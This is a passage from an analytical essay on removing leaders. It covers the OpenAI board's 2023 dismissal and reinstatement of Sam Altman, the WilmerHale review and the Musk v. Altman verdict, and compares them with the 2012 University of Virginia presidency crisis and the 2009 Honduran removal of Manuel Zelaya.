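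| He was unfit to lead OpenAI | Complaints from two senior executives, and the incidents above | More likely than not for particular failings; none for the overall verdict | Interviews with other executives |
| He would cause grave harm if he stayed | Inference from the other claims | Reasonable cause at most | Evidence of any plan or preparation |

The directors' best-supported claim was that Altman had been dishonest, if dishonesty includes misleading people by staying silent. Their evidence that he had deliberately lied was weaker, though it probably still met the ordinary civil standard of proof. Sworn testimony has since strengthened the case. Murati has repeated her account under penalty of perjury, and Altman's lawyers have had the chance to challenge Toner, McCauley and Sutskever.

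Whether a leader is unfit is partly a judgement about what the job requires, which standards of proof do not settle. Two people could accept every complaint Murati made and still disagree about whether OpenAI would do better under someone else. Murati herself seems to have believed all her complaints and still wanted Altman back. According to reports cited by Fortune (2025), both she and Sutskever had questioned his suitability for the role, which is hard to reconcile with her later description of her concerns as purely managerial. The directors were entitled to judge Altman unfit, but interviewing more of the executives who worked for him would have shown them how many agreed.

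The directors had the least evidence of future danger, although it may have been what worried some of them most. Murati told Altman in a text message during the crisis that the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi". McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". After the dismissal, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A director who believes that is assigning a very high value to M, the harm the company could do under the wrong leader, and if M is large enough, the threshold formula justifies dismissal on very little evidence.

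The evidence supported an inference that a chief executive who misleads people about small safety reviews will do the same when a review really matters. It contained no plan to misuse AI and no sign of preparation for one. The inference has some merit, but it raises the probability of catastrophe less than it may seem to. If half of all harmless chief executives also sometimes withhold information from their boards, learning that one has done so can at most double the odds that he is dangerous. A 2% probability would rise to about 4% at most.

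The directors could have justified removing Altman by his lack of candour with the board, without relying on the forecast. If he repeatedly withheld what the board needed to know, it was already unable to supervise him in November 2023, whatever he might do later. This was the claim they could best prove, largely from what they had seen themselves and without the Sutskever memo.

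## OpenAI after the removal: why "not consistently candid" failed to persuade

The directors told Altman of his dismissal by video call on Friday 17 November 2023, a few minutes before it took effect, and gave the public their reason within about an hour. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid" with the board, and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors wrote that they anticipated "a seamless transition" to Murati. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the four directors who had voted him out, D'Angelo, was still on the board.

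The directors had better evidence than they showed, so those five days are a fair test of what happens when a board gives a defensible reason without explaining it.

### What the announcement left out

The directors explained the dismissal in two sentences of their announcement and gave more space to Murati's qualifications. They offered no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated, although they could confirm several from their own experience, such as the launch of ChatGPT and his ownership of the start-up fund. Without an example, readers could not tell whether he had failed to mention a product or covered up a crime.

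The directors also wrote that the decision followed "a deliberative review process". O'Brien (2023) took the phrase in its natural sense and reported for the Associated Press the next morning that "a review found" Altman had not been candid. But nobody had carried out the kind of inquiry those words suggest. The directors had relied on Sutskever's memo and their own experience, without interviewing several of the executives it named or asking Altman for his side, so they had no review findings to show anyone who asked.

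In the announcement, the directors also did not describe any harm they expected if Altman stayed. They cited OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all humanity and called new leadership "necessary as we move forward". They came closest to describing a danger when they said that Altman's lack of candour hindered the board. This was a grave charge to anyone who knew that the nonprofit board was the main check on the company, but most employees and investors probably took it for a quarrel about communication.

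The directors tried to show that they were disinterested by pointing out that the board's independent members held no equity in OpenAI. Employees who were about to sell shares could just as easily take this to mean that those members would lose no money if the decision hurt the company.

### Five days in November

The directors planned for Brockman to give up the chairmanship but stay on as an executive. He resigned within hours, and Pachocki and two other researchers followed. Sutskever defended the dismissal at an all-staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. According to McCauley, Altman and Brockman were calling the dismissal an "evil coup".

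Business reporters called the dismissal a "coup", as they often do when a firing is sudden. The word was a poor description of a board using a legal power, but it fit the secret plan, the few minutes' notice and the lack of explanation that people had seen. It also shifted attention from Altman's conduct to that of the directors, who had published nothing that would shift it back. In *OpenAI #12*, the AI newsletter writer thezvi calls the label misleading and thinks Altman's allies used it to spread a false story that safety campaigners had set out to destroy the company.

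Over the weekend, OpenAI's management told staff in a memo obtained by Axios that the dismissal was not due to "malfeasance". Management probably wanted to reassure customers and investors, but the memo hurt the directors. Until then, people inclined to trust the board could suppose that its careful wording concealed something terrible. After the memo, they could no longer assume the worst, and they still didn't know the reason for the dismissal.

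The directors barely took part in the argument over Altman's dismissal, and they were losing it. Other people supplied explanations. Field recalls a "laundry list of conspiracy theories" on the social network X. Some reports linked the dismissal to Q*, a secretive OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The New Yorker has since reported that Altman spent the weekend planning his return with Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, who sent a journalist negative information about the board.

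The board was also losing Microsoft's support. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had little warning of the dismissal. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, he testified in 2026 that he couldn't get a clear answer from the board about why it had acted. Left to guess, he thought "jealousy" or miscommunication might have played a part, and he called the affair "amateur city". By Saturday he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff.

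On Sunday the directors issued a second statement, in which they stood by the decision and wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This was better than Friday's statement because it made clear that the problem was a loss of control over the chief executive, but it still contained no example. Murati texted Nadella that she was not signing it. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who said he would have Altman's dismissal investigated.

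By Monday about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", which they said had jeopardised their work and the company's mission. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return without a board seat and accept an internal investigation. Toner and McCauley would leave, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers would join D'Angelo as directors. Altman later said of the board's legal power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

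### Why the directors said so little

According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati. Much of their evidence had come from her, and she was now running the company on their behalf. If they had named her, her staff would have learned that she had helped get Altman fired. That is a reasonable motive, since people stop confiding in boards that expose them. But it cannot explain why the directors did not tell Murati herself why they had fired him when they asked her to take over.

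The directors did eventually explain their reasons to Murati, who texted Altman in the early hours of Monday that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". By then she had spent much of the weekend trying to bring him back. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, so the board and Murati were each waiting for the other to vouch for the decision.

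Protecting Murati also didn't require the directors to stay silent about incidents that didn't involve her. Without revealing any source, they could have written a paragraph about ChatGPT, the start-up fund and the false claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. They may have feared that a short list would look petty. Few employees would have thought a chief executive should lose his job for not announcing a research preview to the board, and any list would have brought demands for the rest of the evidence. Still, the directors could have shown the fuller evidence in confidence to the people asking for it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

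Fear of lawsuits probably contributed. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that a company lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might bring OpenAI down and that she would be in breach of her legal duties unless she resigned at once. Robison reports that she called this an intimidation tactic. Altman was texting Murati about possible "crazy lawsuits" against him. Lawyers usually advise people in such disputes to say as little as they can. That advice limits a director's legal risk but doesn't account for the damage to the board within days if nobody believes it.

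In the same interview, Toner still declined to describe the incidents behind the dismissal. She said the reason was a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety. In May 2024 she gave examples in public, including ChatGPT, the fund, and inaccurate information about safety processes. Employees had wanted roughly this explanation six months earlier, when it could have affected the outcome.

### The WilmerHale review

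The new board had meanwhile commissioned the inquiry that the old board had skipped. A special committee of directors hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. Both sides can find support in it, partly because its findings concern different questions.

WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means the directors had given their real reasons, which is strong evidence against the theories about Q* or a plot to slow OpenAI down. But a board can report its reasons accurately and still be wrong about the facts, so the conclusion does not quite amount to a finding that Altman had been less than candid. It is also hard to reconcile with the announcement's phrase "deliberative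 review process", given what the firm found about the procedure.

The firm found that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The directors had not acted because they thought the products were unsafe or insecure, because development was moving too fast, or because they were worried about the company's finances or what it had told customers, partners and investors. This matches what Toner had said in December. It is harder to reconcile with the allegation that Altman misinformed the directors about safety approvals, unless we distinguish the fear that a product is dangerous from the fear that the chief executive will not tell the truth about it. The directors seem to have had the second fear, which is an indirect safety concern.

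WilmerHale also found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. In terms of the threshold formula, they had set W, the harm from a wrongful removal, far too low. If they had predicted the staff's reaction accurately, they would have needed more evidence to justify the removal, or would have prepared the company for it first.

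The firm criticized the board for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman an opportunity to address the board's concerns. Even so, the firm found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

### May remove and must remove

WilmerHale's two findings place Altman's case among the many in which a board may remove a leader but does not have to. Many people nevertheless took the second finding as an acquittal.

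The threshold formula leaves a middle ground because sensible people disagree about how bad it would be to wrongly remove a leader or wrongly keep one. Suppose the directors put the chance of serious harm under a leader at 20%, but one calculates a threshold of 10% and another a threshold of 40%. Removal is justified on the first director's figures but not on the second's, so the board may remove the leader or not. If these are the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds, removal is mandatory only above 40% and unjustified below 10%. The law usually gives boards more latitude, because courts tend to tolerate directors' honest mistakes.

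So a finding that the conduct did not mandate removal puts the risk below the top of the range, but does not establish whether the directors chose well within it. D'Angelo's record shows how wide the range can be. He voted to dismiss Altman in November and then, it seems, joined the "unanimous" conclusion four months later that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. He could have made both decisions without changing his mind about anything Altman did. By March 2024 everyone knew the consequences of removing Altman, so the same evidence could support a different decision.

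The word "mandate" is also a problem because OpenAI had no standard that would oblige the board to act. Without one, it is hard to see what could have mandated removal, short of a serious crime. If the board had adopted a rule in 2022 that any chief executive who misreported a safety approval must be suspended, WilmerHale could have determined whether Altman had done so. The reforms OpenAI announced alongside the summary included governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but no rule about when a chief executive must be removed.

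The summary also gave as few details as the original announcement. WilmerHale examined the issues that people had brought to the old board and others it found itself, but the summary does not identify any of them. It did not tell employees what the lawyers concluded about the start-up fund or the GPT-4 approvals. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that no written report of the investigation had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman's recollection was that the directors who joined afterwards had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved in the matter disputed this. OpenAI said in 2024 that WilmerHale had briefed the special committee several times.

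Companies often prefer oral briefings in sensitive investigations, since a written report can leak or be obtained by an opponent in court. That may be a good enough reason not to publish one, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The special committee also had an interest in the outcome. Its members sat on the board installed by the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that the old directors had been right would have undone that settlement. The findings could still be right, and several of them favour the old board. But a summary from Altman's own company gave people who doubted him in 2023 little reason to change their minds.

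### What the verdict in Musk v. Altman decided

The trial of Musk's lawsuit produced the detailed public evidence that the review had not, but the jury did not evaluate that evidence in its verdict. Michigan Public (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have disagreed, but she accepted its decision and dismissed the case.

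The time limit barred Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, as well as a claim for restitution. A claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed because the main claim had failed (The Verge, 2026). Jurors had to decide the time limit first, so they never weighed the merits of the case (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

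The court therefore made no finding on whether Altman had been candid with the board or whether the board should have dismissed him. Neither question was among the claims. The court did not even decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Neither Altman's supporters nor his critics can fairly cite the verdict as a judgment on his conduct in 2023.

### Money, loyalty and the fear of collapse

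Employees might have signed the letter however well the directors had explained themselves, because they had strong financial reasons to want Altman back. His dismissal put at risk a pending share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some employees stood to make a fortune from the sale, which went forward after he returned.

Microsoft also lowered the financial risk of threatening to leave. Threats to resign usually carry weight because the person risks a salary, but Nadella had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. According to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, he acknowledged at the trial that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over, though he denied demanding that the board take Altman back. Spread evenly over 770 employees, $29 billion would come to almost $38 million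 each. Nobody proposed dividing it that way, but the figure suggests how little the staff stood to lose by leaving together.

Loyalty is harder to measure. Hundreds of employees posted hearts or the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online, where colleagues could see who had not joined in. Under that kind of pressure, the 745 signatures reflect far fewer than 745 independent judgements. Some staff had reservations about the outcome, including Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. She testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

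The people who signed have mostly given another reason, that they thought OpenAI was about to fall apart. Sutskever, who has said he signed to save the company, called his reversal "a Hail Mary" at the trial, Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports. Murati said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have collapsed without Altman's return, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). Her texts from the time support this. That Monday she asked Nadella for a public show of support and told him how important it was not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's company.

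Murati has her own change of sides to justify, so she is not a neutral judge of how close the collapse was. The letter itself also added to the danger, because each signature made a mass departure more likely and gave the next person a better reason to sign. thezvi believes that OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not been willing to see it destroyed. The evidence doesn't settle which of them is right, because the directors gave way before anyone found out.

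Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anybody, having supplied much of it, and both still signed the employee letter. Missing information cannot have been their reason, which is evidence against the view that vagueness caused the revolt. But they were two of 745 signatories, and most of the others had seen two short statements and a memo denying malfeasance. The executives' ultimatum and Nadella's complaint suggest that some influential people wanted an explanation and might have behaved differently if they had received one. They might also have rejected the explanation and backed Altman anyway.

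### The University of Virginia in 2012

The University of Virginia offers a useful comparison because, as a public university, it has no shareholders. In June 2012 its governing board forced out its president, Teresa Sullivan, and reinstated her 16 days after announcing her departure. The fullest account is *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

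Helen Dragas, who chaired the board as rector, spent several weeks speaking to its members one at a time. Only one reportedly disagreed outright. Nobody asked for a meeting or contacted Sullivan, and nobody used the procedure the board had adopted seven months earlier for evaluating the president. On 2 June, Dragas and the vice rector drafted a press release announcing Sullivan's resignation. Six days later they told Sullivan that they had the votes to remove her and asked for an answer within 24 hours. She agreed to resign because she believed a fight would harm the university.

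The 10 June announcement quoted Sullivan as citing a "philosophical difference of opinion" with the board. She later told the investigators that she had no idea what this referred to, and that she and Dragas had settled on it "because some reason was needed for the press release". On the day of the announcement, Dragas told a hurriedly assembled group of vice presidents and deans that the university needed bold leadership and a faster pace of change. When the faculty senate demanded a full explanation, Dragas declined to say more, saying that personnel matters were confidential.

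The reaction was similar to the one at OpenAI, but slower. The senate passed a vote of no confidence in the board, and about 2,000 people gathered outside the board's meeting. The provost publicly questioned whether he could continue working for the board. The alumni association received more than 6,000 emails, few of them supporting the board, and some donors withdrew support or threatened to. The dean whom the board had chosen as interim president suspended negotiations to take the job. The state's governor then told the board to settle the matter at its next meeting or he would ask every member to resign. On 26 June the board voted unanimously to keep Sullivan.

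Unlike the OpenAI directors, Dragas eventually published a fuller case. On 21 June she listed ten challenges facing the university and faulted its leadership for having no long-range plan. This did little to help her, because people at the university could check her claims. The board had told Sullivan not to draw up a strategic plan when it hired her. Everyone the AAUP investigators considered knowledgeable told them that the university's finances were sound. Dragas warned of a "coming tsunami" in online teaching, but staff had been running online programmes for about two decades. She conceded that the board had done "the right thing, the wrong way". The investigators rejected this because they thought the board had never informed itself well enough to know whether it was the right thing, and they called the decision "procedurally and substantively arbitrary".

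The AAUP represents professors and has long argued that faculty should have a say in choosing and removing presidents, so it was not a neutral investigator. The board declined to meet its committee. Dragas replied in writing that the draft report contained "multiple errors of fact", but did not list them, and referred the AAUP to the board's earlier submissions to the university's accreditor. After publication, the board said it stood by that reply (University of Virginia, 2013). But the accreditor, which had the board's full account, was also critical, and placed the university on a formal warning over its governance. The board changed its own rules to require a two-thirds vote, at a meeting of all its members, to remove a president.

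The investigators also questioned the claim of confidentiality. They argued that because the president of a major university is a public figure, the law would protect statements about the reasons for removal if the board took due care to make them accurate. They thought it would also protect a private discussion with a faculty body that had responsibility in the matter. Altman was at least as public a figure as Sullivan. If a similar rule applied to him, the OpenAI directors could have given a short, accurate list of incidents at less legal risk than one would infer from their silence.

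| | OpenAI, 2023 | University of Virginia, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| First public reason | Not "consistently candid" | A "philosophical difference of opinion" |
| Time to respond | None | 24 hours to resign |
| Evidence behind the reason | Partly strong, but unpublished | Weak, in the AAUP's judgement |
| Announcement to reversal | About 5 days | 16 days |
| Staff's financial stake | Shares, with a sale pending | No shares |
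| What made protest safer | Microsoft's job offer | Tenure, for many professors |
| Outside pressure | Microsoft and other investors | The governor, alumni and donors |

The Virginia case shows that people can revolt against an unexplained removal even when they have no shares to protect. At OpenAI, money may still have been enough on its own. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of loyalty, because both leaders were popular with their staff. Nor can it separate the effects of vagueness, secrecy and surprise, because both boards gave a vague reason, acted in secret and announced the removal without warning.

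Both groups of protesters had some protection, which may matter more than shares. George Cohen, the chair of the faculty senate, said that without tenure the professors would very probably not have been so outspoken or persisted so long. Microsoft's job offer gave OpenAI's employees similar protection. Staff who could lose their livelihoods might have disliked either decision just as much but kept quiet.

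These two cases are also limited as evidence because both are famous for the removal having failed. Boards dismiss many leaders with a sentence about new directions, then hear little more about it, and no committee investigates. Estimating how often a vague reason causes a removal to fail would require counting those quiet dismissals too.

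## Honduras in 2009: when a preventive removal is called a coup

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, even if his allies called it a coup. It is much harder to deny that Honduran officials carried out a coup when they removed President Manuel Zelaya on 28 June 2009. They said they were protecting the constitution from a president who wanted to stay past the end of his term. Soldiers took him from his home before dawn and flew him to Costa Rica, ending 27 years of unbroken constitutional government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010* (2010).

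People arguing about the case often confuse whether Zelaya was dangerous with whether his opponents removed him lawfully. The two questions depend on different evidence, and a person can believe both that he threatened the constitution and that his removal was illegal.

### What Zelaya's opponents feared

Honduran presidents could serve only one term, and Zelaya's was due to end in January 2010. Article 374 of the 1982 constitution forbade any amendment of the ban on re-election. Under Article 239, an official who proposed changing the ban lost office immediately and could not hold another for ten years.

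On 23 March 2009 Zelaya ordered a national vote on whether to add a "fourth ballot box" to the November general election. Voters would use it to decide whether to convene an assembly to rewrite the constitution. His opponents suspected that the assembly would lift the ban on presidential re-election. A truth commission, quoted in a 2015 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, found that they also worried that an early assembly might cut short the next president's term and keep Zelaya's Liberal Party in power, with or without him.

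The evidence about what Zelaya wanted seems contradictory. The truth commission found that he had publicly said re-election would be on the assembly's agenda. The US Embassy in Tegucigalpa's *Open and Shut*, a confidential cable of 24 July 2009, says the embassy knew of no public statement that this was his purpose. The BBC's *Honduras Truth Commission rules Zelaya removal was coup* reports that he repeatedly denied seeking another term. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a president can put re-election on an agenda while denying that he wants it for himself. Still, his opponents were inferring his intention from a proposal that had other possible purposes.

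The proposal was also several steps away from giving Zelaya a second term. The poll itself would not have changed any law. The November election had to include the fourth ballot box, voters had to approve the assembly, the assembly had to lift the ban on re-election, and Zelaya had to win office again. As an illustration, if each step had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Each step would also have given courts, legislators and voters another opportunity to stop him.

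Some of his opponents predicted that Zelaya would move much faster, dissolving Congress the day after the poll and convening the assembly himself. The embassy called this "supposition". Evidence of such a plan would have made the opponents' case for acting before the poll far stronger, because Congress might not have been able to act afterwards.

Zelaya's opponents had examples from the region. Cassel (2009), in *Honduras*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law, quotes testimony to the US Congress by Cynthia Arnson, a Latin America specialist. She described elected presidents in Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela who had used constitutional reform to weaken the checks on their power. Those precedents made it reasonable to fear that Zelaya would do the same. But they were evidence about a type of leader, so the case against Zelaya had to rest on what he did.

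### What the courts had ordered

There was plenty of such evidence. On 8 May the chief prosecutor asked an administrative court to declare the vote illegal. On 26 May, with a ruling close, Zelaya cancelled the vote and ordered a "national opinion poll" on a similar question for 28 June. The court suspended the original vote the next day, and on 29 May it extended the order to any other act that would have the same result. The same day, Zelaya announced that he had ordered the army to provide logistical support for the poll.

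The court sent Zelaya three notices in June, the last giving him five days to report how he was complying. It received no answer, according to *Honduras*, an August 2009 Law Library of Congress report by Norma Gutiérrez, a foreign law specialist. An appeals court had meanwhile rejected Zelaya's challenge.

The head of the armed forces, Romeo Vásquez Velásquez, then refused to guard the ballot boxes, and Zelaya dismissed him on 24 June. The Supreme Court annulled the dismissal. On 25 June the electoral tribunal declared the poll illegal and had the ballot materials taken to an air force base. Zelaya and a group of supporters went there and took the materials back.

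The embassy thought several of the allegations against Zelaya looked valid, but pointed out that he never held the poll. According to the Law Library, the court had also suspended all acts in support of the vote, and retrieving the ballot materials was surely one of them, which weakens that defence. The allegation about Vásquez Velásquez was less clear-cut because the constitution let a president remove the armed forces chief freely. The Supreme Court objected because Zelaya had removed him for refusing to break the law.

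Officials therefore had clear and convincing evidence that Zelaya had defied the courts, most of it in decrees, rulings and notices that anyone could check. They had at most reasonable cause to believe that he meant to seek re-election, and they had published no evidence for their prediction that he would dissolve Congress. They could have based the whole case against him on his disobedience without proving what he would do next, just as OpenAI's directors could have relied on lack of candour.

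### The arrest, the flight and the letter

The chief prosecutor's criminal complaint, which reached the Supreme Court by 26 June, sought something close to a provisional suspension followed by a hearing. It accused Zelaya of treason, acting against the form of government, abuse of authority and usurping the functions of others. The prosecutor asked the court to arrest Zelaya, tell him the allegations, hear his testimony and suspend him from office. The court appointed one of its justices to handle the case, and that justice issued a warrant for Zelaya's arrest.

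At about 5 a.m. on 28 June, soldiers shot out the locks at Zelaya's residence, seized him in his pyjamas and put him on a plane. The warrant required them to bring him before a judge. No Honduran court had authorised exile, and the constitution forbids expelling any Honduran. Some defenders said that keeping him in the country would have led to a bloodbath. That was a serious concern given the crowds he could summon, but it was an argument for holding him somewhere secure. A week later the armed forces' senior legal adviser acknowledged that the military had broken the law by taking him abroad.

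That afternoon Congress heard and accepted a letter in which Zelaya supposedly resigned. Zelaya promptly denied writing it. The truth commission later found the letter false and noted that no deputy had asked anyone to check its origin or authenticity, according to the Honduran outlet Revistazo. Deputies already had good reason to doubt the letter, because soldiers had escorted Zelaya out of the country, which would have been unnecessary if he had resigned voluntarily.

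Congress then issued a decree that did not mention the letter. In it, Congress disapproved of Zelaya's conduct, removed him and made its president, Roberto Micheletti, head of state. Micheletti was next in the constitutional line because the vice-president had resigned to run in the coming election.

The decree also disrupted the court case. On 29 June the Supreme Court sent it to an ordinary trial court on the ground that Zelaya no longer held high office. The hearing that could have tested the evidence before his removal never took place.

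### The defenders' legal case

The Law Library report contains the most careful argument that Congress acted lawfully. Congress had repealed the constitution's impeachment clause in 2003, and no remaining clause expressly let it remove a president. But Article 205 let it "approve or disapprove" the executive's administrative conduct and, separately, interpret the constitution. Gutiérrez reasoned that Congress had implicitly interpreted its power to disapprove of a president's conduct as including the power to remove him.

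The report also found that the Supreme Court could try a president and ask the "public forces" to carry out its orders, but the embassy thought only the police could execute a warrant. Gutiérrez agreed with the critics, however, that the army had directly violated the constitution by flying Zelaya to Costa Rica.

On the rest, Gutiérrez concluded only that the courts and Congress had applied the law in a way that Honduran authorities judged to be legal, which was a narrower finding than many of Micheletti's supporters assumed. Opinio Juris' *The (Arguably) Legal Coup in Honduras* (2009) called this a formal conclusion, because under it almost any interpretation is legal if the body making it follows the right procedure. CounterVortex's *Honduras* reports that 13 Honduran deputies wrote to the US Congress to complain of errors and bias. They noted that the only legal expert Gutiérrez had consulted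 was Guillermo Pérez-Cadalso, a former Supreme Court justice who, by her own account, had testified in Washington as "a concerned Honduran citizen".

The argument also depends on a vote that may not have been valid. Article 205 required two-thirds of all members of Congress to approve an interpretation of the constitution. Supporters described the vote against Zelaya as either unanimous or 123 to 5. The embassy found that nobody had recorded a vote, and a source in the congressional leadership told it that too few deputies had been present for a valid one. If that source was right, Congress could not have adopted the interpretation that Gutiérrez attributed to it.

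The same clause also lets Congress approve or disapprove the conduct of the judiciary, the electoral tribunal and the chief prosecutor. If disapproval included removal, as the proposed reading holds, Congress could dismiss the Supreme Court by decree whenever it disliked a ruling. It is hard to believe that a clause about administrative conduct was meant to give Congress that power.

Defenders of the removal later argued that under Article 239, Zelaya had automatically ceased to be president when he proposed the assembly. Neither the court file nor the decree relied on this article. Cassel asks when exactly Zelaya stopped being president, who decides, and on what evidence. The embassy added that by this argument Micheletti had also lost his post, because he had considered legislation for a fourth ballot box.

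Article 239 resembles a triggering standard because it names a forbidden act and a consequence, but it does not specify who must establish the facts or how strong the evidence must be. An automatic rule of that kind is dangerous because anyone who wants to replace the leader can announce that the leader has already lost office.

### How others judged the removal

The Organization of American States (OAS), the main regional body, condemned the coup on the day it happened. The United Nations General Assembly followed on 1 July. On 4 July OAS members voted 33 to 0 to suspend Honduras, the first suspension under Article 21 of their democratic charter. The governments voted before any detailed inquiry, and many had their own reasons to oppose soldiers deposing presidents. But the forced exile, the fact that mattered most to the legal question, was already public knowledge.

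The United States joined the vote but avoided the term "military coup". A formal finding that one had occurred would have required the government, under American law, to suspend certain aid to Honduras. The administration suspended much of the aid anyway, as a matter of policy. Cassel calls the removal a coup but acknowledges that it did not look like a classic Latin American one, since no general took office and Congress and the courts kept working. In Cassel's view, international lawyers should defer to a country's own authorities on close constitutional questions, but the question in Honduras was not close.

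In a private cable to Washington, the US embassy said it had "no doubt" that the army, the Supreme Court and Congress had conspired in an illegal coup. It was also fairly sympathetic to their predicament. Nearly all the country's institutions believed that Zelaya had abused his powers, and the constitution didn't clearly say what to do about it. They resorted to the traditional method, "a bogus resignation letter and a one-way ticket to a neighboring country".

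The two sides agreed in October 2009 to set up the truth commission. Eduardo Stein, a former vice-president of Guatemala, led it, and it reported in July 2011. It found that Zelaya had broken the law by ignoring the courts, that his insistence on the poll was "a point of no return", and that he shared responsibility for his removal. It also found that the removal was a coup and that Congress had no authority to depose him or appoint Micheletti. The commission also criticized the OAS for sending a mission to accompany a poll that Honduran authorities had already declared illegal.

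The commission's conclusion that the constitution lacked a sufficiently clear procedure for dealing with a president who attacked it is open to doubt. The Human Rights Foundation's *Honduras* (2011) replies that the constitution and the code of criminal procedure already provided for a trial before the Supreme Court, and that Zelaya's opponents could have removed him lawfully by completing one. The foundation is an advocacy group defending its own earlier report, but the embassy and Cassel describe much the same procedure. The prosecutor had already begun that procedure, so a lack of clarity is a poor excuse for abandoning it two days later.

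| Who judged | Zelaya's conduct | His removal |
|---|---|---|
| Honduran Supreme Court | Serious enough to prosecute, including for treason | A "constitutional succession" |
| Law Library of Congress | No finding of guilt | Lawful in the view of Honduran authorities, except for the exile |
| US Embassy in Tegucigalpa | Some allegations valid on their face, none tried | An illegal coup |
| Cassel | In breach of a court order | A coup |
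| Truth commission | Illegal | A coup |
| Human Rights Foundation | Unconstitutional | A coup, when a lawful trial was available |

Nobody in the table clears Zelaya, and only the Supreme Court defends the removal without reservation. The court was not impartial, since it was judging its own conduct. Its statement on 28 June praised the armed forces for defending the rule of law, and none of its statements over the next two months mentioned that soldiers had flown Zelaya out of the country.

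It remains uncertain whether the fear was well founded. In April 2015, the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber declared the ban on re-election inapplicable. The ruling suggests that Zelaya's opponents overestimated M, the harm of failing to act, if they treated a second presidential term as a catastrophe in itself, though it does not excuse him for disobeying court orders in 2009. They needed evidence that he would escape all control by the courts, which is a greater danger than a president lawfully winning another election.

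They also seem to have underestimated W, the harm of acting wrongly. The BBC reports that the truth commission attributed 20 deaths to the repression that followed. The commission found that police and soldiers killed at least 12 people through excessive force, and thought that state agents might have singled out the other eight, who were opponents. It put the economic losses at 20.25 billion lempiras, roughly $1 billion at the time.

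### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled a now-standard list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They count an event as a coup attempt if it is "illegal and overt" and soldiers or other elites within the state carry it out to unseat the sitting chief executive, whether or not anyone dies. An attempt succeeds if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

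The 2009 removal of President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras has been classified as a coup. Zelaya was the sitting executive, the army and Congress were part of the state, they acted openly, and his replacement, Roberto Micheletti, governed for about seven months. Only the illegality is open to argument. A defender might say that Zelaya's exile was a separate offence committed during an otherwise lawful removal, but soldiers had already ended his control of the government by force when Congress met. One of the articles in Congress's decree concerned the replacement of an absent president, and Congress was filling a vacancy that the illegal act had created.

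Powell and Thyne count an attempt to remove a leader as a coup only if it is illegal, because political pressure is common wherever people are free to organise. During mass protests in 2008, for example, a Thai general advised the prime minister to step down. Powell and Thyne exclude this case because the general's advice was legal. While checking earlier lists of coups, they rejected 45 events because the attempt to remove the leader had been lawful, which suggests that scholars too can mistake an abrupt legal removal for a coup.

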